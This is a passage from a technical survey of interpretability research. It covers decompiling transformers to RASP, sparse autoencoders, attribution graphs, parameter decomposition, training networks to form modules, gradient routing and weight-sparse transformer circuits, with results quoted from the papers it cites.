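RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate ordinarily trained transformers into a dialect called D-RASP. It has four main operations:

| Operation | What it does | Counterpart in the transformer |
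|---|---|---|
| select | Scores how much each position should read from each earlier one | Attention scores |
| aggregate | Averages a variable over positions, weighted by those scores | Output of an attention head |
| element_wise_op | Applies a function at each position separately | MLP layer |
| project | Turns a variable into scores for the next token | Unembedding |

The first step is an exact translation. At the start of a transformer, the residual stream is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. An attention score between two places in the text therefore splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes a "select" with its own matrix, whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions.

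Describing an attention head by its token-with-token matrix removes the arbitrary basis of the residual stream. The matrix is EᵀQᵀKE, where E is the token embedding and Q and K are the head's query and key weights. Rotating the stream and the weights together doesn't change this matrix.

The translation approximates one step, normalization, in which a transformer rescales each vector in the stream by an amount that depends on the vector itself. Huang and colleagues replace each normalization with a fixed linear operation. This works only if the replacement barely changes the model's behavior. They then give a separate variable to every path that information can take through the heads, so the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model with four layers and four heads per layer becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

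The second step, causal pruning, puts an adjustable gate on each part of the program and trains the gates to remove as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's. It prunes in stages, so it never has to write out the full program. The last step replaces the remaining matrices and MLP functions with simple standard ones, such as "equal to the current token" or "one position back", where this keeps the output close enough. Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

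Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on algorithmic tasks such as sorting, copying and finding the most frequent symbol, and on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. They trained the models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150.

| | Models generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
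|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

For the most frequent symbol, the 16-million-line program shrank to three lines. A one-layer model for the same task, initially translated into 56 lines, gave an equivalent three-line program.

One of the recovered programs handles brackets nested up to four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. After each symbol, it has to output which symbols may come next. Here is the program with its variables renamed:

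```
shares  = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
scores  = project(allowed, unchanged)
output  = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line computes the shares of the text so far that are "a", "b" and the marker that begins every string. The second line applies the model's MLP function to these shares. No standard function matched it, so Huang and colleagues worked out its rule from sample inputs. The rule allows "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the marker's share. It allows "b" if "a" has the larger share, and allows the string to end if the two shares are equal. The last two lines turn the result into a yes or no for each symbol.

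| Text so far | Share of marker | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| marker a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | a, b |
| marker a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
| marker a a a a b | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | a, b |
| marker a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a, end |

The marker is necessary because attention computes averages rather than counts. There is always exactly one marker, so the model can use the marker's share of the average as a unit for measuring nesting depth.

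The program also suggests why models that generalize are easier to decompile. Its rule doesn't depend on length, so a model that implements it should work on longer strings too. According to an earlier theoretical conjecture, transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. Decompiling a model that relies on patterns tied to particular positions or lengths would take many lines, and the model would tend to fail on lengths that weren't in its training data.

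The success criterion favors models that generalize, because the program has to match the model on inputs up to length 150, including any mistakes the model makes on long inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried requiring a match only at the training lengths. Some of the failed models could then be decompiled, but others still couldn't, even though they performed well at those lengths.

Ordinary training can produce a network with a short program inside it, but an analyst can't predict which program. The models for nesting depths of 2 and 12 weighted opening and closing brackets differently and used more complicated versions of the same algorithm. The model for depth 3 couldn't be decompiled because replacing its normalization changed its behavior. Two models copied strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols appears more than once, but one relied on an MLP and the other used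 only attention.

Some patterns do recur. The program for copying a string without repeated symbols records which symbol precedes each position, then finds the current symbol's earlier occurrence and outputs the symbol that followed it. Interpretability researchers call this an induction head and have found it in real language models. It resembles the motifs that help reverse engineers recognize a piece of code. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program, though parts of one might.

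### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have other tools for analyzing large models after training. These tools don't reduce a model's performance, so training for structure is worthwhile only if it provides explanations that these tools can't.

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction is one of the model's features, which would undo superposition. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to models as large as GPT-4, and Anthropic was still developing new versions in June 2026 (*Circuits Updates*, 2026).

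In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dictionaries contain the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

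Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones, such as versions whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. When the features were used to edit a model's behavior, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. Trained autoencoders may still find real features, but high scores on these measures don't show that they do.

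In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list further problems. Some dictionary entries are never active, some duplicate others, and broad features split into narrow ones. Autoencoders trained from different random starts can also find different features, so the dictionary depends partly on the autoencoder.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another as a model processed a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, builds these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate what the MLP layers compute. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders, the output matched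 the original model's in about half of cases. According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, researchers from several organizations have since replicated and extended the method.

For a given prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" to supply whatever the transcoders miss, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly only because of these two steps. In related graphs, removing error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the readable part of the graph depends on a part that remains unexplained. Because attention is fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended where it did.

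The choice of features can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the training loss favors transcoders that skip features in the middle layers. The loss penalizes every active feature, so one early feature that writes directly to late layers adds less to the loss than a chain of features. The graph may therefore show one step where the real model computes its answer in two.

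Transcoders are also specific to one set of weights. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact stored in a model and applied the existing transcoders to the edited version. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score, which measures how much of the graph's influence passes through features instead of error nodes, fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score did not change appreciably on prompts about neighboring facts, and further training of the transcoders on general text did not reverse the drop. SAILR's rules, by contrast, carried over to other compiler versions.

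### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each token.

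Their training objective is stricter than the deletion test for circuits. The output should stay nearly unchanged after removing all the unneeded subcomponents together, and also after removing any selection of them, wholly or partly. This excludes cases where two subcomponents have large effects that cancel. It also excludes a decomposition with a separate set of subcomponents for every input, because the sets for other inputs would interfere when left in. Checking every selection would take too long, so training uses random selections and ones that an optimizer has chosen to change the output the most.

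They decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents. Processing an average token takes 205 of them. Many have recognizable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to newlines. The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss as the decomposed model.

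| What remains in the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed subcomponents | 2.94 | 12% |

The short description of about 205 subcomponents per token therefore loses a good deal of what the model learned. The decomposition also fails under a long enough search for a damaging selection of subcomponents. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition must withstand every attack, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

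The results also show that attention heads, though easy to locate, don't necessarily divide the computation the way functions divide a program. One head in the second layer seemed to specialize in attending to the previous token, but in the decomposition, a single pair of subcomponents produced this behavior across several heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues used one subcomponent to edit the model by hand to make it complete emoticons with the letter "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the manual edit, even though they had chosen a task that suited their method. They point out that they haven't recovered a program. Their graphs show which subcomponents influence which others, but nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph alone.

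Researchers have relaxed some of the method's requirements to scale it up. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied an earlier version to GPT-2-small and found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and they narrowed the choice by tying each component to a feature in the model's activations. They also trained the components to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the whole model's.

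In a test on Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge had to spot the one example that didn't belong among examples that activated a component. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20%, the rate expected by chance, with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. But Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that any selection of unneeded components be removable, because including it gave mixed or worse results. They also decomposed only one weight matrix in each of the three models they compared.

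## Experiments that train networks to form modules

After ordinary training, an analyst has to look for whatever structure emerged. Some researchers have instead changed training so that networks divide into modules. Early evidence that this could work came from simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly mutates a population of small networks and keeps the best ones.

### Changing goals and costly connections

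Kashtan and Alon evolved small circuits of logic gates (*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, 2005). Every 20 generations, the goal switched between (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. The circuits that evolved had a separate part for each XOR, and small changes could adapt them to the other goal. Circuits that evolved toward one fixed goal also solved it, but they seldom had separate parts.

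In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. They evolved networks to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of a tiny artificial retina. Selecting for performance alone mostly produced entangled networks, while adding the penalty produced modular ones.

Goals that share subproblems directly reward parts that solve those subproblems. A connection cost rewards only sparse or short wiring, so the parts will match subproblems only if the task can be separated, as the retina task can into its two sides. Most of the methods below still use a penalty or reward on connections, which is easy to add to a training loss.

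### Rewarding separable clusters

Filan and colleagues, whose n-cut measures how much connection strength crosses between clusters, also trained networks to lower it. The n-cut depends on a discrete choice of clusters, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. They penalized eigenvalues of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A) instead. A network with k completely separate parts has k eigenvalues equal to zero, and a network that almost separates has k small ones. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, so they added the next three to the loss:

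loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

They tested this on small networks that classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Each row of the table gives the average for ten networks, each divided into 12 clusters.

| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
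| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut and did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the weights lowered the n-cut further. The penalty had therefore changed the sizes of the weights without arranging them into good clusters. With pruning, the arrangement improved too, and the share of a typical cluster's connection strength that went outside the cluster fell from 59% to 46%, but the networks made over 50% more errors.

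Another method takes less computation because it changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average weight size the same. They then trained the networks as usual. The resulting networks were more clusterable and just as accurate. Neither method worked well on convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. As with ordinary networks, a low n-cut doesn't make the clusters understandable.

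### Penalizing long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and charged for each connection according to its length:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d·|w|

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the neurons it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases have a similar penalty. In one experiment, each layer is 2 units wide and neighboring layers are 0.5 apart. Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, so a connection straight up has length 0.5 and one between opposite ends has length 2.5. For the same weight, the penalty on the longer connection is five times as large.

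Gradient descent can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons at opposite ends of their layers. Every 200 steps, the method therefore tries swapping important neurons, along with all their weights, with others in the same layer, and keeps the swaps that shorten the connections. Swapping doesn't change the network's output. The penalty on connection length favors orderings of the neurons that people can read as a diagram, while an ordinary penalty on weight size is the same for every ordering.

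The results are easiest to interpret for networks that learn formulas. One network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and it split into two parallel parts that shared no inputs. Another had to compute the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). It had a layer with a single active neuron, whose value closely tracked the quantity under the square root. In the first network, Liu and colleagues could even read off how it computed a square:

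x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

where σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the activation function. This gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, where the exact answer is 1.

On modular addition (the remainder of a + b after division by 59), the network also divided visibly into three parts, but removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a form of voting, in which the parts correct one another's errors. An analyst can't explain the network's answers by studying one part alone.

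The layout is also hard to predict. When Liu and colleagues changed the starting weights by random amounts of about one millionth, the modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections in the later layers were quite different. Different random starts gave different numbers of modules, usually an odd number. Each network was readable after training, but the method gives an analyst no rule for predicting where to look.

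| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Distance formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss on the distance formula rose about tenfold but stayed low. All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work at a larger scale.

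### Modules in networks that choose actions

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle's *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a length penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and moved an agent around a small grid. In two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. In another task, it had to go to the correct key out of two.

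They replaced d·|w| with a logarithm, roughly log(d·|w| + 1). Under the original penalty, two weights of 1 are penalized as much as one weight of 2 over the same distance. With the logarithm and a distance of 1, the total penalty is 1.39 for the two weights and 1.10 for the single one, which favors concentrating the network's connections in fewer weights. After training, they pruned small weights and trained further without the penalty.

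The networks formed a module for each axis of movement, so each module has a function that a person can name and test. Soligo and colleagues confirmed these functions by disabling one module at a time, setting all its parameters to −50. In the three-dimensional task, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for the key task, disabling another cut up and down moves by 95%. The share of actions that ended in failure didn't rise in the obstacle tasks, so the remaining modules still produced sensible actions.

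The modules didn't separate completely where they needed the same information. In the key task, both kept using the input that identifies the correct key, however strong the penalty was. With a weaker penalty, the modules also overlapped more. Disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the success rate fell by an average of 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but only 0.8% in the key task. The modular networks had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters, and training took 17% longer.

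With the penalty, a network trained to play the video game Pong formed only one module, but its few remaining connections still let Soligo and colleagues see that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. This works only because that opponent follows the ball. They removed this input and retrained the network, and its performance dropped only slightly. Having few connections can therefore make a network useful to inspect, whether or not it divides into modules.

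### Training with blocks

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons of neighboring layers into matching blocks and reward connections within them:

loss = prediction loss − λC

The clusterability, C, is the share of connection strength that stays within the blocks, so it equals 1 when no connection crosses between them. It is much simpler to compute than eigenvalues, and researchers applied it to image classifiers, small transformers and the language model GPT-2 small.

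Golechha and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to be modular. In each, they found the circuits, or parts of the network, needed to recognize each type of object in the CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average. They report that training for modularity didn't reduce overall performance on the tasks they tried. A smaller circuit gives an analyst less to read, but the analyst may still not be able to understand it.

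The researchers ran the language model with only one of its four clusters on at a time and counted, for each example, how many clusters failed to give the right answer alone. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model but only about 1% in the modular model, so the clusters had become less dependent on one another. However, on most examples, only one or two of the modular model's clusters failed, so the other two or three were each sufficient alone. This suggests that the clusters duplicated work or that many predictions barely needed them, and neither would mean that the clusters had specialized.

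On modular addition, the modular transformer seemed to learn the same algorithm that earlier researchers had found in ordinary transformers. Dividing a network into blocks can make its algorithm easier to find without changing which algorithm it learns.

Splitting a layer into separate blocks also limits superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with its width. If a full layer had room for e²⁰ directions, or about 485 million, four equal blocks would have room for only 4 × e⁵, or about 600. Golechha and colleagues argue that this limit makes features easier to find, but they acknowledge that it reduces what the network can express. A block can still hold more features than it has neurons, and they suggest training sparse autoencoders on the blocks. This fits Olah's view that an analyst needs coherent variables even when the modules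 are clear.

### Assigning places with gradient routing

The methods so far encourage modules but leave training to decide what each one does. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the designer decide. Their method controls which training examples can change which parts of a network. In a simple version, the update to a parameter θ on example z is

θ ← θ − η · m(z) · ∂L/∂θ

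where L is the loss and η is the step size. The designer sets m(z) to 1 where the example may change the parameter and to 0 where it may not. Cloud and colleagues apply such masks to gradients as they pass backward through a few chosen layers. The network's output on the example stays the same, and only what it learns from the example changes.

In the first experiment, a network learned to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. Digits 0 to 4 could update only the top 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. Training also penalized the size of the numbers. A separate decoder that saw only the bottom 16 could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was almost constant. This result is notable because a network trained on only half the digits usually compresses the other half well too.

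*Gradient Routing* assigned a meaning to one coordinate of the residual stream before training a language model with 303 million parameters. Ordinarily, no coordinate of the stream is special. Whenever the next token was "California", the method blocked the gradient to every other coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with the chosen coordinate included "California", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a single number to that coordinate made the model write about California.

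Cloud and colleagues routed only one token to the coordinate, but related words moved there too. They call this absorption. Once a region contains features for the labeled examples, those features also reduce the error on similar unlabeled examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

Absorption requires the region to take part in predictions on unlabeled examples. Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate what a model of children's stories learned from stories that mention forests or trees. They compared their method, gradient routing, with one that uses separate sub-networks for forest stories and other stories. When some forest stories had no label, the separate-network method failed because the sub-network for other stories learned about forests from the unlabeled ones. Gradient routing still worked and removed more forest knowledge than training on filtered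 data did, although the model became worse at other stories.

In their largest test, the rest of the model also came to depend on the module. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "vaccine" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.9 on ordinary web text. A little further training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

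### Measuring leakage

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter. The original method blocks gradients at activations, but some weights that produce a layer's output can still learn from the routed data. Their version blocks updates to the weights themselves and trains the rest of the network to work without the routed part. They tested it on a model trained on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish.

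| Training text | During prediction | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Spanish | The whole network is on | The Spanish part |
| Labeled English | The Spanish part is off | The rest |
| Unlabeled | The whole network is on | Everything |

In this test, both languages could also update the embeddings, since Spanish has many tokens of its own.

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens, 20% of the Spanish text, unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the remaining network predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is about 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish tokens, which they took as the leakage. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less. They also found that, with no masks applied, unlabeled Spanish text would mainly change the Spanish part, as absorption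 predicts.

In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the researchers routed biology articles to one part of the model and then deleted that part. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, the same as a model trained without biology and related subjects. After a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is over, relearning took only 13 million. This suggests that the deletion removed knowledge and didn't just hide it. The routing method needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general topics.

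Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules beside the main MLP in each layer, with one module per topic:

output = main MLP(h) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h)

Each mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a topic always updates that topic's module, and the designer chooses how often it also updates the shared network. Updating the shared network more often improves performance on the topic but weakens the separation. On some batches of general text, a random module is also on, so that the shared network learns to work with or without it.

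The experiments measured performance as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. On children's stories with four separated topics, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on and 0.94 on general stories. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. On stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 with the deadline module off, and a model trained without such stories scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because most of what a model needs to predict one kind of story also applies to the others, and removing a module can't remove this shared knowledge.

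Roland and colleagues also separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters. GRAM matched filtered training at keeping and removing these topics, and performed nearly as well as an ordinary model on general text. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, its results stayed close to those of filtered training, and removing a topic had a larger effect in larger models.

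Gradient routing is the closest match here to a calling convention, because it specifies a location in advance without explaining the computation there. An analyst can check the location by switching the module off. But a calling convention locates single values, whereas each topic module in the 800-million-parameter model is an ordinary MLP with 49 million parameters. The four topics made up only about 1% of the training text, so the convention covers a small part of what the model learned and leaves the rest of the network as hard to read as before.

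### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore have many more parameters without using all of them on every token. *Grouter* (2026) calls this design the dominant way to scale up language models in pretraining. If experts were understandable modules, many large models would already have some of the structure that the experiments above are meant to create.

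The design guarantees that an expert the router doesn't select for a token has no direct effect on that token, so an analyst can ignore that expert when analyzing it. But the selected experts read from and write to the same residual stream as everything else, and the design doesn't require each expert to have a single purpose.

Training usually encourages the router to use all experts about equally, which avoids wasting capacity. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) argues that balanced use isn't the same as specialization. It proposes sending examples to the same expert when training on them would change its weights in similar directions, which improved accuracy when fine-tuning language models to classify text. Such experts specialize in examples that are convenient to learn together, but a person might not recognize what those examples have in common.

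Superposition can occur inside experts too. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that, in toy models, experts represented features more cleanly when a smaller fraction of the experts was active at a time. This supports using many experts and activating only a few at a time, although the features in toy models are much simpler than those in a language model.

Some researchers have designed experts to be interpretable. Monet, a 2024 system by Park, Ahn and colleagues, has 262,144 experts per layer, so that each can be narrow enough to have one meaning. It builds them from shared pieces, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. The researchers could remove knowledge of particular subjects or programming languages by switching off the corresponding experts. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes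 a model that keeps few neurons active within each expert and favors the experts whose activity is sparsest. The model predicted text better than GPT-2 and had more interpretable neurons than ordinary models. Both designs bring experts closer to individual features, so they address Olah's concern about variables more directly than a few large modules do.

A designer can also assign the experts' roles. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two experts to reach either a diamond or a ghost on a small grid. When a label showed which one the agent had reached, only that object's expert learned from the attempt. Using the diamond expert alone then steered the agent toward diamonds, even when no label was available. With labels for 5% of the squares, the method performed about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

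*Grouter* separates the choice of experts from the rest of training in another way. It copies the routing pattern of a trained model into a small network, then keeps that network fixed while training a new model. This is meant to speed up training, but a fixed router would also let an analyst know before training which expert will receive a given token. The analyst would still have to find out what each new model's experts do with their tokens.

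## Experiments with networks whose weights are mostly zero

Dividing a network into modules still leaves many connections inside each one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections themselves by making almost every weight in their transformers exactly zero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream.

The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect clearer neurons when most weights are zero. Giving each feature its own neuron takes more neurons but far fewer connections, as in the earlier example with a million ANDs, so it is more efficient when neurons are plentiful and connections are scarce. Limiting the number of nonzero weights also removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because rotating a sparse matrix generally fills in its zeros.

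### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers and a stream of 2,048 channels. They learn from Python code written by OpenAI's language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step updates the weights as usual, then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two weights and an update leaves it with 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, the last two become zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it one of the largest in its matrix.

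At the start of training, every weight may be nonzero. The number allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that reducing the number gradually helped substantially. They also kept one dense part, a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. The table's meaning is obvious, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens commonly follow which.

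These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to keep the sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the correct quotation mark. Another is to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable name, which depends on whether the program created the variable as a set or as a string.

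For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The search gives every node an adjustable number, called a mask. A node with a positive mask works normally. If the mask is negative, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The model's weights don't change during the search. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimize

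task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of keeping a node. A switch between on and off has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. A final search finds how many nodes are needed to bring the task loss down to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The ratio was similar for stricter and looser targets. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the connections in the string-closing circuit as both sufficient and necessary, because ablating a circuit's own units makes performance collapse.

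### A circuit with few outside connections

In the string-closing circuit described earlier, an attention head finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The type is encoded as a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single mark.

Suppose the string so far has ten tokens, and the head's attention score is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at the other nine tokens. Attention computes each token's share by taking the exponential of its score and dividing by the sum of all ten exponentials. The opening mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94% of the attention, so the head copies almost exactly the value stored there. A positive output favors a double closing mark, and a negative output favors a single one.

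The circuit's four main components are the two neurons that respond to quotation marks, the channel that matches queries with keys, and the channel that carries the value. Together they have only 41 connections, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task beforehand. An analyst could look at all 41 connections in an afternoon, but not at the thousands that a single neuron has in a dense network.

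They also checked what the circuit's nodes do on the rest of the training text. One node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero everywhere else. They chose this node as a good example, and other nodes in the circuit respond to additional things.

### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

In a harder task, the model must close a Python list with "]" if the list is flat, or with "]]" after the last row of a nested list. To do this, it needs some measure of how many brackets are open.

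In the circuit, the embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into a bracket detector. This head attends almost equally to every token, so it outputs the detector's average over the whole text. A second head, in layer 4, applies a threshold to this average. It has an attention sink, a learned amount that competes with the tokens for attention, so the head can attend to nothing. The model writes "]]" only if the average is large enough to overcome the sink.

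An average falls as the text gets longer, which suggests two ways to fool the model. The table shows both, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", wrong |
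| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |

Both worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on the full, unpruned model. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar capability. This is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit can describe what a model really does, because the circuit led to a prediction about inputs outside the task, and the prediction came true even for models trained without the constraint. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered from a small transformer avoids the problem with long texts because its unit, the marker's share, also shrinks as the text gets longer.

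Reading this circuit from the weights alone would be much harder than reading the string-closing one. The third circuit the researchers studied in detail tracks the type of a variable and is between the two in difficulty. When the program contains "current = set()", one head copies the variable's name into the position of "set()". Later, another head finds that name and retrieves the type stored with it. These steps resemble the two steps of an induction head, so this may be a pattern that analysts could learn to recognize.

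| Circuit | Components described | Their connections to the network | Reading it without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | Probably possible |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | May be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | Likely difficult |

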